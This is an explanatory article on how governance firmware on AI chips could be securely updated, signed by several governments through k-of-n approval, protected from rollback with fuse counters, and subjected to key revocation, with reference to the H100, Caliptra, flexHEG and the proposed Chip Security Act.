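# Secure Remote Updates and Key Revocation for Governance Firmware on AI Chips

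## What governance firmware is and why it must change after sale

Governance firmware is low-level code, on or beside an AI chip, that reports on the chip's use or restricts it under rules set by someone other than the owner. The rules might come from a government, several governments acting together, or a manufacturer carrying out their orders. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to run AI workloads, usually a data-center GPU. A handful of companies design and make the advanced ones, and a leading developer may use more than 100,000 of them to train its systems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that hardware is a promising point of control, since chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad. But a chip stays in service for years after it leaves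 the factory, and whoever writes its rules will want to change them in that time.

Every modern accelerator already runs firmware. In NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU introduced in 2022, firmware on a small control processor starts the chip and manages its resources. Customers' programs run on the main cores and don't touch this firmware. A governance rule would also run in firmware, as a short test plus the numbers it depends on. For example, a rule could cut a chip's speed to 1 percent if its license has expired. This example comes from a proposal by the research organization RAND, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) includes in a survey of 20 governance mechanisms. A chip's ruleset is the set of conditions it enforces at a given time.

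Most proposed rules belong to one of these kinds:

- An operating license is a signed, limited permission without which the chip stops working or slows down.
- A location check times the chip's reply to a distant server. No signal outruns light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most about 1,500 kilometers away.
- A workload limit caps something that large-scale AI training needs. One proposal would hold traffic between chips below 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group.

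### One update, from the signer's desk to a running chip

Suppose an engineer at NVIDIA has fixed a fault in the H100's firmware, and the fix has to reach chips in customers' data centers. The new firmware is a file, *m*. A hash function H turns it into a short string of fixed length, H(*m*), often 256 or 384 bits. Changing a single bit of *m* produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the whole file.

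The signer then makes a digital signature, which relies on a pair of matching numbers: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signature is σ = Sign(private key, H(*m*)). Anyone can run Verify(public key, H(*m*), σ), which succeeds only if someone holding the private key signed exactly that hash. Knowing the public key does not help anyone forge a signature. The security of updates therefore depends on who can use the private key, because a signature made with a stolen key or under coercion passes the chip's check just as a legitimate one does.

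The file and its signature can now travel to the customer over any channel, even an untrusted one. On the H100, some firmware is stored in flash memory on the circuit board, where an update overwrites it, and some comes with the driver, the software on the host computer that operates the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) intercepted an H100's startup sequence and found that the driver sent signed firmware images to the chip over a dedicated channel.

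New firmware takes over when the chip restarts. Checking begins at the root of trust, a small part of the hardware that nobody can alter after manufacture and that checks other code before it runs. From there the chip goes through secure boot, in which each stage of code runs only if its signature checks out. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, gives the rough order for the H100, and Gu and colleagues fill in the later steps:

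1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip called the external root of trust starts first. It controls the flash memory and any update to it, and it authenticates the firmware of the next processor in line.
2. That processor, the Foundation Security Processor, sits on the GPU itself. Its own read-only startup code checks the same firmware a second time.
3. The Foundation Security Processor verifies NVIDIA's signatures on the images that came with the driver, and launches them on the GPU System Processor, the control processor that manages the chip.
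4. A further processor, SEC2, handles keys and protected data transfers.

Once the firmware is loaded, hardware prevents it from being modified until the next reset, according to NVIDIA's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

Each chip also needs a unique identity. NVIDIA writes a unique identity key into the H100's fuses at manufacture. A fuse is a one-time-programmable bit, which can go from 0 to 1 but never back, so its contents survive restarts and changes of owner. (Manufacturers also use fuses to count firmware versions.) The identity key makes attestation possible, the last step of an update. As the chip starts, it hashes its firmware and settings, then signs a report of the hashes with a key derived from its identity key. A remote party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values NVIDIA publishes for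 each release.

Secure boot keeps unsigned code off the chip, but it may still accept a signed release from two years ago. Attestation lets an outsider see which release is running.

The public record is incomplete even for this well-studied chip. According to the forum reply, part of the GPU System Processor signs the attestation report. Gu and colleagues conclude from patents and experiments that SEC2 signs it, and they note that an NVIDIA talk named the Foundation Security Processor instead. They consider the difference unimportant for security because both of the processors they compare are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who already trusts NVIDIA, but a foreign government that had to accept binding rules in this firmware would be relying on a chain that specialists at IBM and Ohio State University had to piece together from patents, partial source code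 and intercepted messages.

### Why the rules cannot stay fixed

The most obvious reason to update governance firmware after sale is to fix bugs. Security researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and Gu and colleagues point out that the repairs require timely updates to firmware and microcode. Code that checks licenses or measures location would be newer and less tested. Whoever holds the chip may also prefer to keep a flaw that lets it run without a license, whereas customers want flaws that expose their data to be fixed.

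Policy also changes, sometimes faster than hardware. In October 2023 a US executive order set reporting requirements for AI training above a threshold of computing power, and in January 2025 a new order revoked it. A chip with that threshold permanently built into its silicon would have kept enforcing it after the order was revoked. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One group of researchers that Ansari cites has already recommended raising the figure to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly.

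Changes in AI techniques may make rules outdated faster than anything else. According to a figure in Ansari's survey, the computation used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, which would multiply it by 256 in four years. A cap on training computation that only the most ambitious developer would reach at the start of that period would apply to many developers by the end. Other changes weaken such a cap, because developers can gain capability it doesn't measure by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by spending more computation when a model answers instead of when it learns. New techniques also weaken the limit on traffic between chips. Researchers have found ways to distribute large-scale training with a hundredth of the bandwidth, and startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

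Long lead times make these problems worse. Ansari cites an estimate that governance features in chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to become widespread. A rule fixed at the start of development would therefore be five and a half to eight years old by the time it applied to most relevant chips.

There is still a case for fixing rules in silicon. A chip whose rules cannot change has no update channel for a thief to capture or a government to abuse, and a buyer knows at the time of purchase what the chip will and will not do. This might suit a few narrow rules that nobody expects to revise, but it fits badly with how most proponents think about hardware governance. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, prioritize flexibility because they say researchers today cannot anticipate every policy use of these mechanisms. Keeping that flexibility after sale requires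 a way to update the chip.

### When the owner is the adversary

In an ordinary update, the manufacturer and the device's owner want the same thing, and the signature is meant to stop a third party from inserting harmful code. Governance firmware is different because monitoring chips for violations implies, as O'Gara and colleagues put it, a threat model "in which the users themselves could be attackers". The owner holds the device, can open it, controls the computer it is plugged into, and may decline the update.

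The H100 was designed for a partly similar situation. Its confidential computing mode protects a cloud customer's data from the company that operates the machine, so the design already distrusts someone with control over the hardware. But Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from its scope. A cloud customer can accept those exclusions, because an operator who cuts the power gains little and loses business. For a regulator, however, the excluded threats are central. An owner can block the regulator's update without any technical skill by never installing the new driver or by keeping the machine off the network.

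Attestation would expose the refusal, at least when the chip can be reached. The consequences then depend on what the verifier can withhold. In confidential computing, the customer checks the report and sends no data if it looks wrong. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same logic inside the machine, where the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds. A regulator has no data that the owner wants, so it needs something else to withhold. This is much of the appeal of an operating license, which the owner must keep renewing.

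How much protection a chip needs depends on who owns it. Ansari separates adversaries into three tiers, which is more useful than asking whether a chip is "tamper-proof". One tier is commercial actors, who want to avoid license costs or reporting duties. They mostly use logical attacks: modified firmware where secure boot is weak, disguised workloads, and exploits of flaws in license-validation code. Signed firmware and a properly enforced boot chain can, in principle, deal with most of these attacks.

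Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can also attack chips physically, using commercially available tools. They might read a key from tiny variations in a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage as it checks a license so that the check gives the wrong result. Ansari doubts that the smallest proposed security circuits, at about 40,000 transistors each, leave enough room for the defenses that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary.

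States have semiconductor laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and rewire it with an ion beam. The work is slow and done one chip at a time, and Ansari judges it economically implausible for thousands of chips. The greater danger from a state is a backdoor planted during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would carry it. Ansari therefore proposes that cheating should cost commercial and non-state actors more than compliance does, and that cheating by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, roughly as nuclear inspections work.

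Ansari's analysis of states is reassuring because physical attacks do not scale, but updates make possible an attack that does. Someone with a stolen signing key could use the same mechanism that repairs a whole fleet at once to subvert it, by writing firmware that every chip trusting that key would accept. They would need neither a laboratory nor access to the chips' insides.

### The problem as a research question

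*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) appears to be the first research agenda to include this problem. Its question 74 is how governance firmware on a chip can be "modified or updated while the chip is in operation" without making it vulnerable to attackers. This is one of nine questions on the security of computing hardware. The discussion after them covers trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor, such as the H100's confidential mode) and tamper resistance, but does not return to updates.

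On the H100, new firmware takes effect only after the chip resets, which interrupts whatever the chip is doing. That may be its share of a training run spread over thousands of chips. Designers could keep the ruleset separate from the code, as signed data that the running firmware reads. A new threshold would then take effect without a reset, but a fix to the code would still need one.

Changing governance firmware securely after sale involves five problems that call for different tools. The first is deciding whose signatures a chip should require before it accepts a change, and whether a company, a government or a group of governments should hold that power. The second is that an owner may want to reinstall an old release with a known hole, and that release still carries a valid signature. The third is revocation. If someone steals a signing key, or mathematicians break the algorithm behind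 it, millions of chips have to stop trusting signatures they were built to trust, and the message telling them to do so also needs a signature. The fourth is reaching chips on isolated networks and chips whose owners want to avoid new rules. The fifth is abuse, since whoever controls the updates of a country's AI chips can threaten to switch them off. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, and a political problem that engineering will not remove.

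### Where deployment stands in December 2026

Nobody has publicly documented an AI chip in service that enforces a governance rule in its firmware, but the underlying security features exist. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs ship with secure boot and attestation. On the Blackwell generation, the H100's successor, confidential computing covers up to eight GPUs and encrypts the links between them. Ansari's April 2026 survey is out of date on this point, since it describes confidential computing as limited to one GPU at a time, but its ratings of enforcement mechanisms are more accurate. It classes hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning plausible to engineer but without a working prototype. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. It shows that customers will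 accept a chip that checks for a license, at least when the purpose is sales and they have agreed to the terms.

NVIDIA's most relevant product is Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software it announced in December 2025. The software lets customers track their chips' performance across data centers, and the data could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). It does not stop or slow a chip found in the wrong place, and NVIDIA would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The company opposes mandatory tracking, as Tom's Hardware reported, even though it has built a tool that gives operators a chip's rough location.

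The US Congress is considering mandatory tracking. On May 15, 2025, a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act to keep export-controlled chips from reaching China. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described the bill as requiring chipmakers to build in location verification before export. In an earlier interview with Reuters, one of its cosponsors, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said he wanted rules for tracking chips and also rules to prevent unlicensed ones from booting. The boot restriction would be governance firmware in the full sense.

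The bill has since become less strict. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which defines a chip security mechanism as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so the law could take full effect without any new firmware. This version would also require reports to the department when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, including when there is evidence of tampering.

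The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives said otherwise in technical discussions with him. Their reaction, in his account as relayed by Newsroom America in November, was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. A study that Ansari cites gives Foster some independent support on feasibility. It found that location checks by response time are feasible in the near future, with several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years. "Untested" is harder to dispute, since neither a study nor a private assurance is a trial on a large fleet whose owners are trying to cheat. All of this evidence concerns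 locating a chip, which is a smaller task than making it obey a rule that changes.

Congress may settle the matter through the annual defense authorization bill. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the versions already passed by the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Chip Security Act is one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version, and Rehman expected the final text in December. If the March wording becomes law this month, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027. Commerce would have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to require them. The newer text lets the department decide whether to act on its findings, which the 2025 draft required it to do.

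## Who may sign a change of rules

A law that put rules into AI chips would have to specify a signing authority, the party or group whose signatures a chip requires before it accepts new firmware or rules. NVIDIA alone is the signing authority for the H100's firmware. Most governance proposals would add a regulator or several governments, but they differ on what the added parties would sign.

### Code, rules and licenses

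Whoever signs firmware code decides what the chip does, including how it checks every other signature. Whoever signs a ruleset, or only its parameters, changes the conditions that the existing code enforces, such as the size of training run that needs approval. Whoever signs operating licenses decides whether a particular chip may keep working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives an example of a license, a small file that names one chip, allows it 10¹⁵ clock cycles (about a week of use at typical GPU speeds) and carries an ID number so that nobody can use it twice.

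A license gives its signer more targeted power than a ruleset does. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that a ruleset is generally the same for everyone, so its signer cannot easily single out one company. But a government can refuse to renew one owner's license because of a failed audit, or for no stated reason. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, treat whoever holds the license-signing key as the governance authority, but that is true only while nobody else can replace the code that checks the licenses.

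In Petrie's design, the manufacturer can replace the firmware that checks the regulator's licenses. The firmware file contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature on the file stops anyone else from altering that key. But the manufacturer could sign a new version with a different public key or no license check, and every chip would accept it, even if the regulator's private key remained secure. Petrie notes that a thief with the manufacturer's key, or an employee who slipped in a backdoor, could do the same. He also suggests that two thirds of a group of regulators might have to sign each license. This would protect against a leaked regulator key but not against replaced firmware, which need not check for the regulators' signatures.

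Hardware can take this power away from the manufacturer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes storing the license-checking key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit's physical pattern. Thousands of small circuits across the chip each check licenses independently, and no firmware update can change the key they use. The drawback is that the regulator cannot change it either, even after a theft.

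OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust, allows keys to be changed but gives them separate jobs. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes one key for signing the owner's code, one for releasing the chip from its current owner, and one for endorsing the next owner. The chip maker may endorse a new owner, but it cannot unlock a chip that an owner has locked. This limit depends on the startup code that checks the owner's signatures. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, that code is updatable and signed by the chip maker, so a dishonest maker could presumably sign a version that skips the check.

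A regulator's signature therefore binds the manufacturer only if a component the manufacturer cannot update requires it. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, has some of the necessary parts. Its read-only startup code hashes the vendor's public keys supplied with a firmware file, and CHIPS Alliance, which publishes the design, specifies that the boot fails if the result differs from a hash in the chip's fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* also provides a separate register for the hash of an owner's public key. A governance version could use a similar register for the hash of a regulator's key, provided the read-only code required both the manufacturer's and the regulator's signatures on every firmware file.

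### How a chip counts approvals

The second slot could also hold a list of several governments. Under k-of-n approval, an update is valid if at least k of n named approvers have signed it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give pseudocode for the check. They wrote it for flexHEG, a proposed design in which a small "guarantee processor" sits next to the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure and enforces the rules. The procedure starts with the firmware file, a set of signatures labeled with their signers' names, a table of the approvers' public keys, and the number k. It then runs as follows:

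1. Hash the firmware file, and start an empty list of approvers who have validly signed.
2. Take the next signature. If the name on it is not in the table of approvers, skip it.
3. If the name is already on the list of valid signers, skip it.
4. Verify the signature against the hash, using that approver's public key. If it passes, add the name to the list.
5. If the list now has k names, accept the update. If not, go back to step 2, and reject the update when the signatures run out.

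Without step 3, a single approver could attach three signatures to a file and meet a threshold of three. Checking that the signatures differ would not catch this, because in many signature schemes one key can produce any number of different valid signatures on the same file.

Programmers made this mistake in The Update Framework (TUF), widely used open-source software for protecting updates, which relies on thresholds of this kind. GitHub's *Incorrect threshold signature computation in TUF* (2020) records that the Python version counted repeated signatures from one key separately, so an attacker with one valid key could reach the threshold alone. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but a similar one later appeared in new code that checked replacement lists of top-level keys, as GitLab's *Python-TUF vulnerable to incorrect threshold signature computation for new root metadata* (2022) describes.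 The second flaw was close to harmless because an attacker also needed valid signatures from a threshold of the old keys, a condition listed by the security company Fluid Attacks. Since specialists in secure updates got this count wrong twice, chip designers should test it very thoroughly before putting it into a chip's read-only code.

The pseudocode adds a name to the list only after its signature passes, so a forged signature in an approver's name cannot prevent the real one from being counted. The check for duplicates compares names, not keys. If the table listed the same public key under two names, its holder would have two votes, so whoever compiles the table has to make sure each key appears under only one name.

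Suppose that the approvers are the United States, China, the European Union, India and Japan. The choice of k then has these consequences:

| Signatures required (k) | Approvers needed to force a rule through | Approvers needed to block one | Keys that can be lost before updates stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

When a rule change needs signatures from k of n approvers, it takes k approvers to force a rule through and n − k + 1 to block one, and updates remain possible after the loss of up to n − k keys. The numbers needed to force and to block always add up to n + 1. With five approvers, therefore, each extra signature required means that forcing a rule through takes one more approver and blocking it takes one fewer. Raising both numbers requires a larger set of approvers. At 5 of 9, for example, it takes five to force a rule through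 and five to block one.

A chip cannot distinguish a lost key from a refusal to sign. If a rule change requires all five signatures, a fire that destroyed one government's only copy of its key would have the same effect as a permanent veto.

The same arithmetic applies to operating licenses, but here a chip's owner has to worry about how few governments can block a signature, because a refused license stops the chip. If all five governments must sign each license, any one of them can stop a chip by refusing, whereas if one signature is enough, all five would have to refuse. Petrie and colleagues allow for either arrangement, or for a majority.

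### Who should hold the keys

Leaving the manufacturer as the only signer requires no new institution, and the company knows its code and can repair a flaw quickly. The usual objection is that the manufacturer has a conflict of interest. Petrie argues that manufacturers should probably not decide who gets a license, since they may want to avoid the bad publicity of denying one. He also expects them to care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers than about strict enforcement, and wants unaffiliated auditors to review the design. A rival government also objects because it would have to trust a foreign company and any state that can give that company orders.

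Petrie's own proposal, which puts the regulator's key inside manufacturer-signed firmware, is a compromise that favors speed. He estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six, and that existing chips could receive it as an update. The regulator would decide on licenses, and the manufacturer could deliver them from its existing servers. Because the manufacturer can override the regulator, the design suits a country that regulates its own chip companies and can punish them for cheating, but it offers other countries very little.

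International proposals therefore give a group control of the firmware itself. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggested putting compliance firmware under multilateral control, with several parties renewing the firmware through jointly signed broadcasts. Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out the politics in more detail in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In their basic configuration, every member of a small set of major states or blocs must sign each firmware update, and the factory loads the members' public keys during assembly. No member can then rewrite the rules for its own benefit or suddenly abandon them, and a new rule requires real agreement that a risk exists.

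Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that requiring unanimity has drawbacks. The approver least worried about a risk decides whether there will be a rule against it, and a larger group is likely to include someone even less worried. Agreement also takes longer as the group grows, which is a problem because AI develops quickly. Smaller states get no say unless they form a bloc that signs as one approver.

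The veto is most dangerous when the update is a repair. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way around the restrictions on a very large number of chips. If it then withholds its signature from any further change, the flaw stays open and it alone is free of the rules. They think that even the possibility of this could make a binding ruleset unacceptable to many key states. It is a strong argument against unanimity for security fixes, whatever one thinks of it for policy. (An approver could also refuse to sign anything until others meet its demands, which is a problem of coercion.)

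The alternative is a vote by majority or supermajority, in which states may have different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. No single member could hold up a repair, and the group could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. However, a coalition with enough votes might also slow down a type of chip or AI model that mainly one state uses, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to foresee this and to insist on enough votes to block any rule alone, which would in effect restore the veto.

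The paper gives n − k as the number of votes a state needs for a veto, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a rule. This is one vote too few. Suppose there are 100 votes, a rule needs 70, and the largest state has 30. The other members have 70 votes between them and can pass any rule without its support. To have a veto, the largest state would need 31 votes, or the threshold would have to be 71. The error does not affect the paper's argument, but a state that used this formula to negotiate its voting weight would end up one vote short of a veto.

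Most of this has only been proposed. Ansari rates a related idea, requiring several parties to sign before a large training run can start, as "speculative", with no prototype. His open questions include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, and what to do when one of them does not respond. Firmware updates are easier because no computation has to wait for the signatures. TUF shows that requiring a minimum number of signatures works in ordinary software, but the institutions that would do the signing are much further from existing than the code.

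### Different thresholds, and changing the approvers

Different changes can require different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for an update to the whole system and a smaller majority for a change to a parameter file within a set range. With five approvers, four might have to sign new code, while three could set the limit on training computation anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations. The code would enforce the range by rejecting a file that set the limit at 10²⁸, even if it had three valid signatures. This would let the approvers quickly change settings they expect to revisit, without giving a bare majority control of the chip.

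The list of approvers needs at least as much protection as anything those approvers control. If three of the five approvers could edit the list, they could replace the other two with allies and then sign new code with all five keys. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the list and the procedure for counting signatures are part of the firmware, so anyone who can change the code can change both. Requiring more signatures for other rule changes than for code changes therefore adds no protection.

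The group of signers still has to be able to change, because governments fall, alliances shift and new chip producers appear. In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), a researcher who helped develop flexHEG, says the mechanism should have "a quorum to change the quorum". Control might begin with one country or a few and widen later, without a new generation of chips. This makes it much easier to start, because the first signers need not wait for a treaty. But countries invited to join later have only a promise until the founders choose to sign away their own control.

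Existing systems show how to make the handover safely. In TUF, a new list of top-level keys needs signatures from a threshold of the old keys, to authorize the change, and from a threshold of the new keys, to show that they work. In OpenTitan, the outgoing owner signs the successor's public keys, but the chip keeps the old keys until it has successfully started code signed by the new owner. If the new keys contain an error, the previous owner can still recover the chip.

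Davidad also wants updates to be able to rule out certain future policies permanently, so that approvers can make credible promises to chip owners. Aarne and Petrie doubt whether this is technically feasible. One difficulty is that such a promise needs some rules that no later update can change, and nobody can repair a flaw in those rules without the users' cooperation.

### How approvers keep their keys

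All the arithmetic assumes that each approver controls its own private key. Organizations that sign important software usually keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without releasing the key. They also tend to arrange keys in layers. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes how a carmaker's root key authorizes intermediate keys, which sign the firmware for its vehicles. The root key can then stay offline most of the time.

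A security module prevents the signing key from being copied, but it will sign a malicious file if someone with access submits one. Split custody makes this harder by requiring several people to present their own smartcards or passwords before the module will work. The organization chooses people from different departments who are unlikely to conspire. The chip still receives only one signature from one approver, and outsiders cannot verify how many people were involved, so split custody inside one government is no substitute for signatures from several governments.

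Witnessed ceremonies give outsiders some evidence of how a key is handled. In the best-known example, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, holds scheduled ceremonies a few times a year to use the key at the top of the domain name system. At least three of seven outside keyholders must attend to activate the security module that holds the key, participants follow a published script, and anyone can watch on video. Witnesses must also see the key being created, because otherwise they cannot know whether someone copied it before the first ceremony they saw. Governments could invite one another's observers to such ceremonies, although a state that keeps its key at an intelligence agency may not want foreign visitors.

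Losing a key can be as serious as having it stolen. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the license-signing keys would permanently disable the chips that depend on them. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, each with strict physical security. Every backup gives a thief another target, so an approver has to balance the risk of loss against the risk of theft. A threshold below n makes this easier because the group can still sign after losing a few keys, so each member can keep fewer copies.

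Arrangements for key custody also have to address updates that an approver signs in secret. Petrie and Aarne observe that a signature proves that an approver signed an update, but proving that it did not sign some other update would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a flexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting updates, though they leave the details to future research.

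### Knowing what a file does before signing it

Approvers in a multilateral scheme would receive a binary, the machine code that the chip runs. Machine code is hard to read, so an approver's signature does not show that the approver understood the code. A government that relied only on the manufacturer's description would add no protection by signing.

Source review is a partial remedy. Engineers can read the source code, the human-readable version of the firmware, to look for flaws and hidden functions, but they also need to know that the binary was built from that source. Specialist firms already review source code for security hardware. When NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra, its aims included checking whether anyone could silently drop a measurement from the chip's record of its firmware, and whether the defenses against induced hardware faults were sound.

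A reproducible build closes this gap. The manufacturer gives every approver the source code and the exact compiler, versions and settings it used. (A compiler is the program that turns source code into machine code.) Each approver builds the firmware on its own computers and hashes the result. If the hash matches the hash of the manufacturer's file, the two files are identical, and the approver can sign. Ordinary builds often fail this test even when nobody has tampered with the code, because compilers and packaging tools insert dates and folder names or put files in varying order. Engineers can remove these differences with enough work. Debian, a large open-source operating system, has been doing so since 2013, and most of its packages now build reproducibly.

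The approvers' hashes can match even if the compiler has been tampered with. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could insert a backdoor into a program whose source code was clean. If all five approvers used the same corrupted compiler, they would get identical corrupted files with identical hashes. To guard against this, they would need a compiler that they had also reviewed, or several independent ones to check against one another.

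The manufacturer may also refuse to show its source code to foreign governments. Part of flexHEG's appeal is that a separate guarantee processor can be small, simple and open source without exposing the accelerator's design. Adding governance rules to the firmware of existing chips would be faster, but auditors would find it harder to verify code on a proprietary chip.

Even complete openness may not reveal a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a public US standard for generating random numbers. The National Security Agency is suspected of planting a weakness in it through constants that looked arbitrary. They propose that rival states design the system together and justify every choice to one another. If the states trust each other too little for that, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, built to the same specification, and the device would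 lock down whenever the two processors disagreed. A backdoor in one would then be of little use without a matching one in the other.

Mathematical proof can replace some of the code review. Davidad cites HACMS, a US military research program of the 2010s, as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs. But a proof covers only the properties someone has stated, so the approvers would still have to agree on what the firmware must never do.

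Davidad wants policies that can change as often as every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. No government can review new code that quickly, but it could approve a change of parameters within a range it had studied months earlier. This is another reason to give code and parameters different thresholds. When code needs an urgent repair, an approver must either sign something it has barely read or leave a known security hole open while it reads. If rival governments review the repair, they also learn what the hole is before any chip has the fix.

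## Stopping a return to older firmware

A repair closes a security hole only on chips that can no longer run the old release. That release still has a valid signature, because neither the file nor the key has changed, so any owner who kept a copy could reinstall it. Old governance firmware is useful to an owner even if it has no security hole. Petrie points out that installing a signed release from before the license check existed would remove the check.

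Rollback protection makes a chip refuse firmware that is validly signed but too old. The signer puts a security version number in each release, and at startup the chip refuses any release whose number is below the minimum stored on the chip. The security version number is separate from the ordinary release number. Signers raise it only when they want to block earlier releases, so ten releases in a row may share the same one.

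Rollback protection does not ensure freshness, which means that a chip has the newest valid rules. Suppose a chip's minimum release number is 7 and it is running release 7. The signers then publish release 8, which lowers the limit on training. The chip's minimum stays at 7, because it depends only on the factory setting and what the chip has run since. The chip will refuse release 6, but rollback protection cannot detect that release 8 exists, so the chip will run release 7 for as long as its owner does not install anything newer.

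### How Caliptra compares versions

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, has a detailed public design for this check. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA as contributors to the specification. It also lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server products as committed to using Caliptra. The intended devices include GPUs, but neither that nor NVIDIA's contribution shows that any NVIDIA GPU contains Caliptra.

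CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* assumes an attacker who controls the route by which firmware reaches the chip, such as its flash memory, its recovery interface or the server it starts from. The owner of an AI chip controls all of these. At startup, the check works as follows:

1. Caliptra's read-only startup code verifies the signatures on the firmware's header.
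2. It compares the firmware's table of contents with a hash in that header. The table contains the security version number, so an owner who edits the number also breaks the signature.
3. It reads the minimum from the chip's fuses and refuses to start the firmware if the firmware's number is lower.
4. If the number is higher than the minimum, it requests the burning of more fuses to raise the minimum.

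A chip with minimum *m* therefore accepts a release numbered *v* only if *v* ≥ *m*, and afterwards *m* equals *v*.

A release can also set a minimum below its own number. In an example from a CHIPS Alliance specification, release 10 sets the minimum to 7, so the owner can still go back to releases 7 to 9. Cloud companies want this because a new release may crash their machines. But the specification's detailed rules allow a lower minimum only for the firmware of individual chip components and for the list that sets their minimums. For Caliptra's own firmware, and for the signed manifest that covers the rest of the chip's firmware, the minimum matches the release's own number, so signers who want to let owners return to an earlier release must give both releases the same number.

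Where designers put the governance code would therefore affect how strict its rollback protection could be. If the code were component firmware, signers could test a new release before blocking the old one, but owners could return to looser rules during that period.

### Counting with fuses

Caliptra counts in fuses by burning one more for each step, so 3 is 00000111 and 4 is 00001111. An ordinary binary counter would not work because going from 3 to 4 changes 011 to 100, which requires turning two ones back into zeros, and a burned fuse cannot be reset. CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra's scheme one-hot encoding, while other chipmakers call it a thermometer code because the row of ones gets longer as the count rises.

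The method uses many fuses. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a counter of 255 fuses that the hardware decodes into an 8-bit value.

Fuses can also fail, so the recommended Caliptra layout has three copies of each fuse and reads the result as 1 if any copy is 1. According to CHIPS Alliance, a majority vote would be less reliable because a fuse is far more likely to stay stuck at 0 than to turn into a 1 by itself. The layout also suits a regulator, because all three copies of a burned fuse would have to read as 0 before the minimum dropped and the chip accepted an old release.

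### Who can raise the minimum

In Caliptra, only read-only startup code can burn the version fuses, and it does so before any replaceable firmware has control. The new minimum version must come from a signed file. An attacker who breaks into the running firmware therefore cannot raise the minimum so high that the chip can't start any existing release.

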